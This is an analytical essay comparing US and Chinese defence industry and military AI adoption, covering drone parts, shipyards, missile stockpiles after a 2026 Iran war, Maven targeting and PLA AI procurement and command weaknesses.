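Small drones account for less than 8 per cent of American neodymium consumption, according to The Cipher Brief's *Building U.S. Drone Dominance Brick by Brick*. The article treats this as a problem, because suppliers have little reason to expand for such a small customer. In an emergency the small share might help, because the government could give drone makers priority and disrupt only a small part of the market. That would work only if a factory outside China could turn the metal into magnets.

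Three Chinese companies make nearly half of the world's lithium-ion cells, according to LB.ua. The programme's rules already require companies to assemble battery packs outside China, and from February the cells inside them must also come from outside China. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, no company other than China's CATL yet produces competitive cells on a large scale.

The flight controller is the small computer that keeps a drone stable. LB.ua puts China's share of flight controllers at more than 75 per cent and its share of printed circuit boards at about 60 per cent. The Cipher Brief says most flight-controller boards come from Taiwan, but it is probably referring to the boards that American military drones are allowed to use. Taiwan is a friendlier supplier, but a war over Taiwan could cut off those boards just when the United States needed them. Inspectors who take apart drones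 for the Pentagon's approved list have found counterfeit parts, Chinese components, and chips of unknown origin whose markings or contents had been wiped.

A drone that recognises targets by itself also needs a more powerful processor. American companies design some of the best, though factories in Taiwan make most of them. To fly at night, a drone needs a thermal camera. The British defence think tank RUSI (2025) notes that thermal sensors use germanium, whose export China has restricted.

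Assembly is fairly easy for American companies, which can build these drones at prices approaching Russian and Ukrainian ones, according to Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. But they cannot yet get enough parts. After the programme's first competition, in March 2026, 11 companies received orders for a total of 22,320 drones, half due within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. After more than five months they had delivered 13,440, some of which were still waiting for inspection, and only three companies had finished. Roblin thinks the likely cause is a shortage of parts that meet the rules. Programme officials expected that shortage and hoped their orders would draw companies into making the parts.

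Ukraine's manufacturers deliver hundreds of thousands of drones and similar systems a month, according to *Building the Arsenal*, a study by the Snake Island Institute, a military think tank in Kyiv. At that rate they would make 13,440 in about two days, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because the Pentagon ordered so few. But Ukraine's output depends on Chinese parts, which the United States could hardly count on buying in a war with China.

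China has already used its control of these parts. In September 2024 it restricted exports of flight controllers, motors, carbon frames and cameras to Ukraine and Russia, according to CSIS's *Why China’s UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine’s Negotiating Power*. Russian companies got around the limits by buying whole production lines in China and moving them to Russia, according to a Financial Times investigation described in DroneXL's *China vs. Ukraine* (2026). *China Tightens Drone Export Controls, Adding New Pressure to U.S. Supply Chains* (McNabb, 2026) reports that China announced new licensing requirements for drones and parts in August 2026. China still allows sales to the United States, but suppliers face closer checks on who will use the goods and whether the use could be military, according to *China Tightened Restrictions on Drone Supplies to the US*.

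Ukraine's experience suggests that a determined country can reduce its dependence on Chinese parts within a few years. Almost all the parts in its drones were Chinese in 2022, compared with about 38 per cent in 2025, Kyiv Post reports. However, Ukrainian companies make at most 25 per cent of the motors, flight electronics and thermal cameras, compared with 85 per cent of the frames, according to Militarnyi. Even these figures may overstate Ukraine's independence from China, because a motor assembled in Ukraine can still contain a Chinese magnet.

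The United States has begun to spend heavily on the same problem. In August the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Systems Components* (2026) set duties of 100 per cent on larger drones and some critical parts and 25 per cent on smaller drones, with a 25 per cent duty on further parts to follow in February 2027. It offered relief to companies that build factories in the United States. The proclamation acknowledges doubts about whether American industry could supply enough drones in a war. TechRadar's *America pours $820 million into homegrown drone parts* reports that the Pentagon gave one company, PDW, conditional backing for an $820 million expansion of parts production. The Army has opened its repair depots to similar work, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Opens Depots To Drone Part Production To Fill Massive Demand*. War on the Rocks'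 *At a Glance* (2026) describes an American parts industry that is uneven but broader than many people assume.

### Civilian capacity and military output

China's lead in the drone supply chain is part of a much wider lead in manufacturing, but most of the usual figures count civilian goods.

| Measure | China | United States | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large merchant ships built, 2024 | more than 250, by one company | 5 | Civilian output |
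| Ships and submarines in the navy, 2024 | more than 370 | about 295 | Military stock |
| Consumer drones, share of world market | 80%, by one company | small | Civilian sales |
| Lithium-ion batteries, share of world production | over three-quarters | under a tenth | Mostly civilian output |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | 295,000 | 34,000 | Mostly civilian equipment |
| Electricity generated, 2024 | about 10,000 terawatt-hours | about 4,400 terawatt-hours | General capacity |
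| Rare-earth metals and magnets, share of world production | about 90% | small | Mostly civilian output |

The merchant-ship figures come from The SGNL (2025), and the drone figure for the Chinese company DJI comes from CSIS. The battery shares come from the International Energy Agency, the robot counts from the International Federation of Robotics, and the electricity totals from the energy think tank Ember. The size of the Chinese fleet comes from the Pentagon's 2024 report on China. American warships are larger on average, so ship counts overstate China's relative naval strength.

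There are no comparable public figures for each country's annual weapons production, and nobody can work out from DJI's sales how many drones the PLA receives. Civilian output still has military value, though how much varies greatly. Car battery factories could make batteries for drones, and cheap electricity lowers the cost of refining metals. But a large part of China's electricity goes into making steel, cement and household appliances, which a war would not need in the same amounts.

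Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) write in *Peace Disease* that China's arms industry is producing ships, aircraft and tanks rapidly, but that corruption in the industry has led to defective weapons and poor quality control. If a tenth of a country's missiles fail because someone stole the money for proper parts, its working stockpile is a tenth smaller than recorded, and commanders may not find out until they fire the missiles.

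### Whether shared shipyards help the navy

China's civilian lead is largest in shipbuilding. Its largest state-owned builder, the China State Shipbuilding Corporation, built more commercial tonnage in 2024 than American yards have built since the Second World War, according to CSIS's *China Dominates the Shipbuilding Industry*. The United States has about 0.1 per cent of the commercial market.

Many Chinese yards build both merchant ships and warships. CSIS's *Ship Wars* (2025) sorted 307 Chinese yards into four tiers by their ties to the armed forces. The two tiers with the closest ties contain 15 per cent of the yards but build 40 per cent of China's commercial tonnage, according to Container News' *How global shipping is financing China's navy without knowing it*. Foreign companies buy three-quarters of the ships built in dual-use yards, so customers in countries allied with the United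 States help pay for those yards.

CSIS's *Murky Waters* explains why building merchant ships and warships in the same yards might help the Chinese navy. Merchant orders keep workers and production lines busy between warships, and naval orders keep the yards going through slumps in world trade. In a war, the commercial lines could switch to building and repairing warships. American naval yards have no merchant orders to rely on in this way. CSIS's *China's Opaque Shipyards Should Raise Red Flags for Foreign Companies* points out that yards in the United States and Europe mostly do one kind of work, and that South Korea's Hyundai, which does both, keeps its naval facilities separate.

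Sue Hall and Audrye Wong disagree, arguing in a 2016 chapter on the performance of Chinese shipyards, which Ding cites against Amodei, that mixing naval and merchant work harms both. This is plausible because a merchant yard makes money by repeating a simple hull quickly, while a warship needs dense wiring, weapons, secrecy and long testing. A warship that occupies a dock for an extra six months delays every merchant ship waiting for that dock, and workers who move between the two kinds of work lose practice at each.

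Hall and Wong's productivity figures also suggest that a large shipbuilding industry is not necessarily an efficient one. Chinese workers were between 7 and 17 per cent as productive as Japanese ones, measured by tonnage adjusted for a ship's complexity, according to CIMSEC's *Made In China 2025’s Impact on Chinese Shipbuilding*. Those figures are at least ten years old, and Chinese yards have since moved on to more complex ships. Comparing mixed and specialised yards within China would also be a better test of whether mixing does harm than comparing Chinese yards with Japanese ones.

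Other work finds that the benefits of sharing between merchant and naval shipbuilding are limited. *China's Shipbuilding Industry Development* concludes that little technology passes directly from merchant ships to warships, although a large trained workforce and the ability to build merchant-type ships quickly both matter for defence. The National Interest's *Steaming Ahead, Course Uncertain* describes a naval side with better funding, designers and workers than the civilian side, so the two were less integrated than "dual-use" implies. A student paper, *Effectiveness of Chinese Dual-Use Shipbuilding Within State-Owned Enterprises* (Wineland, 2025), compares build times for individual American and Chinese warships. It finds that sharing helped when China was building simpler ships, but that China now builds its large modern warships in much the same specialised way as the United States.

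These findings are compatible with a large Chinese advantage in war. An inefficient yard can still launch many ships if it has enough docks and workers. Sharing would probably help most with repairs, because patching a hull or replacing an engine requires dry docks, cranes and welders more than expertise in radar. If each navy had 20 moderately damaged ships, and civilian capacity let one navy return 15 of its ships to sea within three months, that navy would gain a good deal. But it would have to keep its yards working under attack, and China's yards lie along the coast nearest to the fighting.

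### How fast civilian factories can switch to weapons

Judging by past cases, companies can switch quickly to simple goods but only slowly to complicated weapons. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in 1941, completed its first aircraft there in autumn 1942 and reached a rate of one an hour only in 1944. Ford could apply its experience of mass production to bombers, but its car factories were not suitable for assembling them, so it needed a new building and new tools. In early 2020 the Chinese car maker BYD started making face masks within a few weeks and said it was soon producing five million a day. In the same year General Motors made 30,000 medical ventilators in about five months.

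Ukraine provides the best recent evidence on weapons production. According to ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*, it went from making thousands of drones a year to millions within about four years, partly by turning its civilian technology sector to war production. Small drones suited this because they use many of the same parts as hobby aircraft and phones, and manufacturers could change one module without redesigning the rest. China has far more of that kind of industry than Ukraine had. Its drone makers could probably begin making simple attack drones within months, and the main delays would be in fitting warheads, securing the radio links and training units to use the drones.

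The solid rocket motors, explosives and fuses in missiles have few civilian uses, so a country cannot make many more of them by taking over a car plant. China's lead in civilian industry therefore gives it the greatest advantage in drones and repairs, and much less in the long-range missiles that both sides would fire in the first weeks of a war. China may have spare capacity for missiles too, but no public evidence shows how much.

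### American missile stocks after the war with Iran

The United States used up munitions quickly in its 2026 campaign against Iran, which began at the end of February and lasted 39 days before a ceasefire. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* examined seven important types of missile and interceptor and found that American forces may have used more than half the stock of four of them. Before the campaign, the stocks were already too small for a war against an equal opponent. In 1999, even the much smaller air war over Kosovo nearly exhausted American stocks of some precision weapons (CNAS 2024).

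The table gives estimates for three weapons, mostly from CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, published in May. The number of Patriots used comes from Small Wars Journal, and the number of THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at high altitude, comes from TWZ's *Severity of America's Depleted Advanced Weapons Stockpiles Detailed in New Report*.

| Weapon | Used by the ceasefire | Recent output a year | Planned output a year | Stock back to pre-war level |
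|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk cruise missile | more than 1,000 | under 200 | more than 1,000 | late 2030 |
| Patriot interceptor (PAC-3 MSE) | 1,060–1,430 | about 650 | 2,000 | after May 2029 |
| THAAD interceptor | 190–290 | 96 | 400 | end of 2029 |

Some weapons are less scarce. American forces fired over 1,100 air-launched JASSM cruise missiles, but CSIS expects the stock to recover within about a year because the Air Force had been buying nearly 500 a year for a decade. Tomahawks are scarcer mainly because the United States bought only 86 a year on average, so the manufacturer had no reason to keep a larger production line running.

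The dates in the table have probably slipped since May, because the fighting resumed. By July the Patriot stock was below 1,000 and the THAAD stock was about 250, according to CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*. The Pentagon moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East, and President Trump reportedly called off a major attack on Iran because of a shortage of interceptors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis*. The United States ran short even though it had better AI than Iran or China throughout.

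Money cannot solve the problem quickly. The Pentagon asked for 188 per cent more funding for missiles in 2027, and experts agreed that this was more than industry could make, according to Breaking Defense's *The Pentagon wants a 188 percent bump for missile procurement* (2026). According to CSIS, if Congress pays for a batch of JASSMs in the 2027 budget, the Pentagon needs about six months to sign a contract, the first missile arrives 36 months later, and the rest take another 11 months. A government that waited until a war began to order such missiles would receive none for over three years.

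The Pentagon has signed agreements with several companies to raise interceptor output. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon moves to triple Patriot, quadruple THAAD interceptor production*, reports that its long-term goal is nearly 14,000 Patriot and THAAD interceptors and that it has arranged a second supplier for Patriot rocket motors. Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* reports that rocket motors are the tightest bottleneck. By November, Lockheed Martin had seven-year contracts worth $58.6 billion for Patriots and $35.3 billion for THAAD.

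If the expansion works, the United States will be able to replace the Patriots it used before the ceasefire much faster. At 650 a year, with half going to allies and partners, replacement would take between three and four and a half years. At 2,000 a year, all for American forces, it would take six to nine months. But the new capacity depends on annual funding from Congress (Military Times, *Lockheed Martin, General Dynamics get framework deals to surge Patriot, THAAD production*, 2026) and on investment by the companies (CSIS, *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*). Most of the missile money in the 2027 request is in the reconciliation bill, and officials already doubted in October that the bill would pass. The Pentagon also gave arms companies 21 days to say how fast they could increase production, but has not published their answers (Oliverio, *The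 Pentagon asked industry how fast it could make more weapons*, 2026).

The Iran war has probably given China a temporary advantage, since China has used none of its own missiles. The Council's *Out of Ammo* argues that the United States must put cheap precision weapons into wartime production now, because many efforts to strengthen the arms industry will take years or even decades. CSIS recommends a mix of expensive and affordable missiles. Both proposals would reduce the number of weapons that take three years to replace, though cheap missiles have shorter ranges or weaker warheads and cannot do every job.

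### Whether AI and robots would widen China's lead

All these comparisons assume that factories work roughly as they do now. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that advanced AI could change this in stages. First, AI would direct human workers minute by minute, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Later, robots would also do the physical work, including building more robots and factories. They estimate that this robot economy might at first double in size about once a year.

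With this kind of growth, the country that starts with more stays ahead unless the other grows faster. China has about five times as many industrial robots in use as the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics. If both countries doubled their robots every year, the United States would reach each level about 2.3 years after China and would always have a fifth as many. If the United States doubled its robots every nine months while China took a year, it would catch up after about seven years. These counts don't measure how capable the robots are, so the starting ratio is only a rough guide.

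*America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* (2025), by the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that China will win the race in robotics. China makes most robot components, and its engineers can test a new part from a nearby supplier within days. SemiAnalysis estimates that a robot arm built in the United States costs more than twice as much as one built in China. Factories that already use many robots also produce the data developers need to train better ones.

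Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that robotics is mainly a software problem, which automated AI researchers could solve. The country with the best AI would then soon have the best robots, followed by the most productive factories. His argument favours the United States, but it depends on the country having better AI, which parity rules out. If the two countries were equal only in their models, the United States could keep some of the benefit through its larger supply of compute. If they also had equal compute, the process he describes would work equally well for both, and China would apply it to a larger industrial base.

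Equal AI might still help the United States more than China where the United States is furthest behind. AI that guides beginners would help an American shipyard that cannot find enough experienced welders more than a Chinese yard that already has them. If AI found a way to make good motors without rare earths, both countries could use it, but China would gain little and would lose one way of stopping American production. The United States would still have to build the factories for those motors, and until they were running, most of the robots it wanted for that work would need Chinese magnets.

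## How quickly armed forces turn AI into fighting strength

An armed force that acquires a new technology still has to change its organisation, training and command so that the technology improves how it fights. This process, called absorption, accounts for much of a country's conversion efficiency in AI, so two countries with equal models and budgets could still end up with unequal forces. If China absorbs AI faster than the United States, the imbalance Amodei feared could arise even if both countries spend the same amount. If China absorbs it more slowly, it could waste much of any extra money it spends.

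### From a model to its use in war

Obtaining a model is usually the quickest step in putting AI to military use. The PLA can download an open-weight model within hours, and the Pentagon can sign a contract, but the terms of access can cause problems later. The Cipher Brief reports that OpenAI's Pentagon contract gives the armed forces access only through the cloud, so they cannot build its models into weapons, sensors or equipment that troops carry. An enemy would try to cut the connection to the cloud early in a war. In March 2026 the US Army announced a project called ARIA to develop AI that works when communications fail, but the project is at an early stage. A downloaded model can run without a connection if the unit in the field has good enough chips.

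The model then needs access to the right data. On the first day of the war with Iran, a missile that US investigators think was probably American hit an elementary school in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting, an American analyst had flagged changes at the site, a former Iranian naval facility, in 2019. But the analyst's software had no link to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, although Congress's auditors criticised the system in 2020. A model without access to the analyst's note could not have used it.

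China's armed forces lack many of the datasets that developers need to train military AI, such as classified images of weapons and recordings of radar signals, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The United States has collected such data over decades of operations near its opponents' forces.

An armed force must also find out how often a system is wrong, and whether an enemy can fool it. Aaron Estes, a former US defence official who now works for a security company, told The Cipher Brief that most military AI programmes get stuck between the prototype and "trusted operational use". Even years of use may not show how well a system works. In *Maven's dawn*, written for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. Civilian harm rose after the armed forces introduced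 AI targeting, and Shabibi found no evidence that it had reduced harm. The rise could also have come from more strikes or different targets, so it does not prove that the software made mistakes.

Training has to teach analysts how to operate an AI system and, as the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues, when to question its recommendations. The second skill is hard to learn from a system that is usually right, because an analyst who has approved 200 correct suggestions in a row has little reason to look closely at the next one.

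Armed forces will probably be slowest to change who makes decisions. Suppose finding a target takes an hour and getting permission to attack it takes two. If AI cuts the search to one minute, the whole process still takes 121 minutes, a saving of only about a third. To save more time, the armed force must let lower-ranking officers approve attacks or let the machine act alone. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) draws on a book by Anthony King, who argues that military AI is mainly a matter of organisation and that most writing about it neglects this.

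### Weeks or decades

Anthropic wrote that a government could field a new AI ability "in weeks, not years", giving autonomous targeting, finding software flaws and coordinating swarms as examples. It cited a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing new equipment has shrunk to weeks. Jeffrey Ding objects in ChinAI that there is plenty of evidence that people have overhyped AI in drones, and says many problems remain before armed forces can use AI drones on a large scale.

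Ding argues mainly from history. He studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, which are useful across most of an economy, and found that all of them took a long time to spread. Electricity changed armed forces gradually over several decades, mainly through communication, transport and logistics, and less through eye-catching new weapons. A field telephone, for example, was of little use until an army had laid cable, trained signallers and let a distant headquarters give orders over the line. If AI spreads in the same way, it may take ten years or more to affect national power much.

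China's armed forces are already using AI for logistics, the kind of work that Ding's history points to. Homeland Security Newswire's *China’s Military AI Logistics* describes software that forecasts what units will need, plans routes and predicts when equipment will fail. One platform uses sensors to track fuel stocks in real time, and the PLA has signed agreements with civilian delivery companies to move supplies over long distances. These applications are easy to overlook when comparing drone swarms. They also depend on commercial networks that an enemy could attack.

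AI differs from electricity in ways that support Anthropic's view. Once an armed force has computers and networks, it can copy a new model onto them without building anything. A model that reads ordinary language can also work with existing reports and manuals, whereas older software needed its data in a fixed format. Most importantly, AI can do some of the work needed to absorb it, such as writing the code that joins two databases, searching old records for errors, inventing test cases and tutoring recruits.

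Suppose, as an invented example, that an armed force needs 24 months to connect a system to its data, 12 to test it, 12 to train people and 36 to change its command arrangements, one after the other, for a total of seven years. If AI made everything except the command changes ten times faster, the total would fall to about three years and five months. Even infinitely fast AI could not bring it below three years unless the armed force also changed its command arrangements faster, which it might do in a war, when delay leads to deaths.

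Ding accepts that AI could be different if it speeds up its own development and spread. He still expects organisations to slow it down, and cites an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers set out to build a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and their main job became designing the conditions in which it worked. Ding expects such adjustments to take much longer across a whole armed force. That seems right, but the experiment also shows how much technical work AI could already take over, and the work of better models should need less cleaning up.

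Armed forces can use some AI abilities with very little preparation. Anthropic reports that developers of the Firefox web browser fixed more security bugs in the month after they got access to Claude Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. They already knew the code and had a routine for releasing fixes. A military hacking unit with a similar routine could probably use a new model just as quickly, so "weeks" is a plausible estimate for finding software flaws. Swarms would take longer because they also need drones, secure radio links and trained units, which a new model doesn't supply.

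Slow military absorption of AI doesn't by itself erase the American lead in models. If Chinese models arrive six and a half months after American ones and both armed forces need three years to absorb them, Chinese forces still get each new ability six and a half months later. The Cipher Brief calls the American lead "effectively meaningless" militarily because armed forces need years to absorb AI, but the lead disappears only if China absorbs AI faster. If China needed two years and the United States three, China would be five and a half months ahead.

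### AI in the war with Iran

The US campaign against Iran in 2026 is the largest known use of AI in targeting. American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that grew out of Project Maven. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven gathered and combined information on enemy positions from radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources. Claude ran inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder.

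US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, this was ten times what was possible before Maven. Some of the increase may not be due to AI, because Israel attacked at the same time and the United States had been collecting Iranian targets for years. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

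Independent evidence on how well Maven performed is scarce, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on it to Al-Monitor. *Pentagon reveals Musk’s Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) describes a sworn statement made in June by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's head of AI. Stanley wrote that Maven's newest tools had helped US forces fire over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours, and credited a government version of Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. But he was defending an xAI data centre against a lawsuit over its gas turbines, so he had reason to stress how much the armed forces needed it.

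These accounts fit both sides of the dispute over speed. The Pentagon used at least two companies' models in Maven during the same war, even though it broke with one of them. Adding a model to a system that already has data, users and approved procedures can evidently be fairly quick. Building the system took much longer. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* notes that Project Maven first tried to bring AI into the Pentagon's work nearly a decade ago. Having such a system also does not guarantee current models, if US planners were indeed using a 20-month-old version of Claude.

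A timeline of "weeks" is therefore most realistic for a country that has already spent years building such a platform. The United States has built one and used it in a large war. It is not publicly known whether the PLA has anything comparable. Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a Taiwan-based analyst who thinks China may have moved ahead in AI for drone swarms, but the article otherwise puts the US armed forces ahead.

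Faster targeting did not bring the United States victory in its war with Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported in late November that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that used the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. AI can also make an armed force use up its missiles sooner, and the United States was already short of several types. Maven depends partly on satellite images, and China, a far stronger opponent than Iran, has shown that it can destroy satellites.

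Ukraine has had to use AI against Russia, a more capable enemy than Iran. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that Ukraine had shown how to put AI into drone operations and adapt it during battle, and that US forces were still learning to do this. US forces mostly use AI for intelligence and planning, well away from the front. Ukraine's engineers learn within days whether a change worked, because units use the drones constantly. Neither the United States nor China can get such feedback in peacetime.

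The Pentagon has ordered faster adoption of AI. The AI strategy that Hegseth signed in January 2026 states that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly. This policy should shorten approvals and contract talks, but it cannot by itself connect an old database, and faster approval may let more errors through. The Minab strike happened seven weeks after he signed it. US doctrine includes an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone did this check before the strike.

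### What the PLA has asked companies to build

The PLA publishes some of its requests for proposals, which describe what it wants to buy and invite companies to bid. For *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They found the requests the same way CSET had found the PLA's contract notices, translated them by machine and read a large subset themselves. The study concentrates on command, intelligence, communications, hacking and targeting, and mostly leaves robots and vehicles for later work.

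Many of the requests would help the PLA find and follow American forces. Some are for software that combines data from several kinds of sensor to track ships. Others are for ways to recognise submarines by their sound or improve the homing of torpedoes. The PLA also wants to map the normal noise, temperature and saltiness of the ocean, since software needs a record of usual sounds to detect an unusual one. In space, it wants algorithms that work out a satellite's orbit and detect when the orbit changes. Most targeting requests concern finding, identifying and tracking targets, and only a few concern assessing damage after an attack.

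Many other requests are for decision support software, which gathers information and proposes actions to commanders. One system would control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others would use news and social media to predict unrest or political crises abroad. The PLA has also asked for tools to detect other people's deepfakes and for systems to make its own, including one that would collect source material in at least ten languages.

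Most of the PLA's requests have small budgets, and many give the company only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA is trying out many ideas cheaply and expects some to fail. According to The Decoder's summary, *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a CSET article by the same three researchers, argues that even failed systems will help the PLA learn and contrasts this with the "glacial" pace of American procurement. But many of the requests exclude companies less than three years old, which shuts out some of the most likely sources of new ideas.

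A delivery date six months away is also a poor measure of how quickly the PLA absorbs AI, because the company delivers a prototype that the PLA may then take years to connect, test and train people to use. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the projects worked or whether any unit adopted them. Their collection includes no secret documents and covers no major weapons. They do not count requests by type, because many are vague or cover several tasks, so readers cannot use the study to compare the effort going into submarines and deepfakes. Other researchers cannot easily check the examples because the requests are no longer online.

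The study is better evidence of what the PLA thinks it lacks. A military that could already track American submarines would have less need to ask dozens of suppliers for help. Jones and colleagues similarly find that submarine and anti-submarine warfare remain a serious weakness of the Chinese navy, though it is working on them.

### Weaknesses inside the PLA

In a November 2026 study for CSIS, Jones and colleagues examined how well the PLA would use its equipment in a war. They interviewed military personnel and officials from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt with Chinese forces at sea, in the air or on land. They also used Chinese and other documents. Most interviewees did not want to be named.

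This method draws on witnesses who have watched the PLA at work, which few outsiders do. But they all come from countries that might have to fight China, and they have seen its ships and aircraft from outside, in peacetime. They know how a Chinese pilot behaves when intercepted, but much less about what happens in a Chinese headquarters. The study also looks for weaknesses to balance a literature that mostly describes Chinese strengths. It lists things that could go wrong but does not estimate how likely they are.

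One of these weaknesses is divided command. Chinese units have both a military commander and a political commissar, who represents the Communist Party. Party leaders see this as a strength because it keeps the armed forces loyal. Jones and colleagues think it could cause disagreement and slow reactions in combat. Reforms over the past decade created permanent headquarters that command several services together. Jones and colleagues still expect joint operations to remain difficult in a major war, because such operations also require changes in habits and culture.

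The PLA might also struggle with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding and attacking unplanned targets. *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026) reports that observers told researchers the Chinese air force is far better at hitting stationary targets than moving ones. This matters less for an opening attack on airfields and ports than for a later hunt for ships and mobile missile launchers. Better AI might help a good deal, and the PLA's many requests for tracking software suggest it hopes so.

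Corruption could damage AI systems in a way that it does not damage tanks, by falsifying the data they learn from. Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates, proficiency reports and maintenance records among the PLA's problems. Software that learns from false maintenance records will wrongly predict which engines are about to fail. Sensors could prevent some of these errors, because a gauge in a fuel tank is harder to fake than a ledger. AI would then be useful against corruption, provided that the officers who gain from corruption allow the sensors to be installed.

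The PLA has little experience to help it correct such problems. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and performed rather poorly. Officers often script exercises, and Chinese studies themselves describe some pilot training as "nanny-style", Ma reports. American forces have fought far more often, but their recent opponents have been insurgents and weaker states such as Iraq and Iran, not major powers. Many of their ships and aircraft are also decades old.

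Xi's purges have removed many of the officers who might have led reform. *Scale of Xi's military purges could hinder China's ability to fight* (Lendon and McCarthy, 2026) reports that CSIS counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022 and another 65 officers missing or possibly purged. The campaign has affected 52 per cent of the PLA's 176 top posts. Bonny Lin, who worked on the count, thinks the purges may have affected readiness. In 2024 the PLA took four days to mount an exercise in response to Taiwanese actions it disliked, but in 2025 it took 19 days in one case and 12 in another. Three exercises are too few to prove that the purges slowed the PLA, and China may have had political reasons to wait.

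The International Institute for Strategic Studies found that Xi's purge had left serious gaps in the PLA's command structure, but called the effects temporary and expected modernisation to continue, according to *Xi's military purge 'creating serious gaps in command'* (Torode, 2026). The PLA can fill empty posts within a few years, but if officers have learned that a mistake or a link to the wrong general can end a career, restoring their willingness to take risks would take longer.

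### Party control and initiative

Strong central control could make some parts of absorbing AI easier for China's armed forces. Joining up databases requires services and agencies to share information they would rather keep to themselves, and a leader who can dismiss any general is well placed to make them share it. In 2016 China created a single logistics force for all its services, which now gathers data from military units, bases and civilian contractors. The United States, by contrast, has tried for years to replace one target database without success. A strong central government can also set common technical standards and force commercial companies to connect their systems to military ones.

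The same control probably does harm once the technology has to change how units fight. Someone has to report failed tests honestly, and local commanders have to be free to use new systems in unplanned ways. Timothy Heath of RAND argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not 10 Feet Tall* that the PLA's system of approvals gives commanders little reason to take initiative. He also infers from decades of half-finished reforms that combat readiness is at best a secondary goal for the Party. Ma reports that the CSIS study similarly found the purges have left weaker commanders who depend more on decisions from the centre.

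Wider evidence from China gives little support to the idea that control makes technology spread faster. Ding notes that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has large cloud companies. He thinks the US armed forces probably lead the world in using private firms to adopt cloud computing. The comparison with AI is useful because both require an organisation to change how it keeps its data. But businesses do not take orders as soldiers do, so this is better evidence about China's economy than about the PLA.

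Party control therefore seems likely to help China obtain and connect AI, but to hinder its testing, training and command. Which effect is larger depends on the weapon. A missile force that strikes fixed targets according to a plan can work well under tight control. Submarine and fighter crews often lose contact with headquarters and then need to make decisions on their own.

### Whether AI can replace experience

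The PLA hopes AI will make up for weak officers. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA values decision-support systems partly because its leaders don't trust their officers' judgement. If the software works, it could remind an inexperienced commander of things a veteran would know, compare hundreds of plans and simulate the enemy's responses. The Decoder reports that Chinese officers and soldiers already practise against AI-controlled enemies on virtual battlefields.

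The PLA says publicly that human commanders have the final say over AI. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles in the PLA's official newspaper from January 2018 to June 2026 and found that the number stating this rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Lim treats these statements as an official commitment, because the newspaper prints nothing without permission, but does not claim that they show what officers really think.

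The number of articles linking AI with command roughly tripled over the same period, so the proportion of them that insist on human authority rose only slightly. Lim's method also counts set phrases, which an official newspaper tends to repeat. But the figures show that the PLA kept insisting on human authority as its interest in AI grew.

Lim argues more broadly that the purges and the enthusiasm for AI both arise because Xi does not fully trust his armed forces to fight well. In January 2026 the government placed the last two senior leaders with substantial operational experience under investigation. That left the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, with only Xi and one other member, who made his career in discipline inspection and has never led troops in the field. The newspaper was praising experienced commanders just as the PLA was losing them. Lim thinks Xi may be willing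 to accept this loss. The evidence is consistent with that reading, but also with Xi simply putting loyalty first and having no plan for AI to fill the gap.

AI is a doubtful substitute for combat experience because someone still has to notice when it is wrong. A commander without that experience has little basis for rejecting a bad plan that looks good on screen. The software's developers also have no recent Chinese wars to train or test it on. They can use data from Ukraine and Iran, but those wars involved different forces and mostly took place on land or against a much weaker side. An opponent could also plant false reports in the public sources that some of these systems use.

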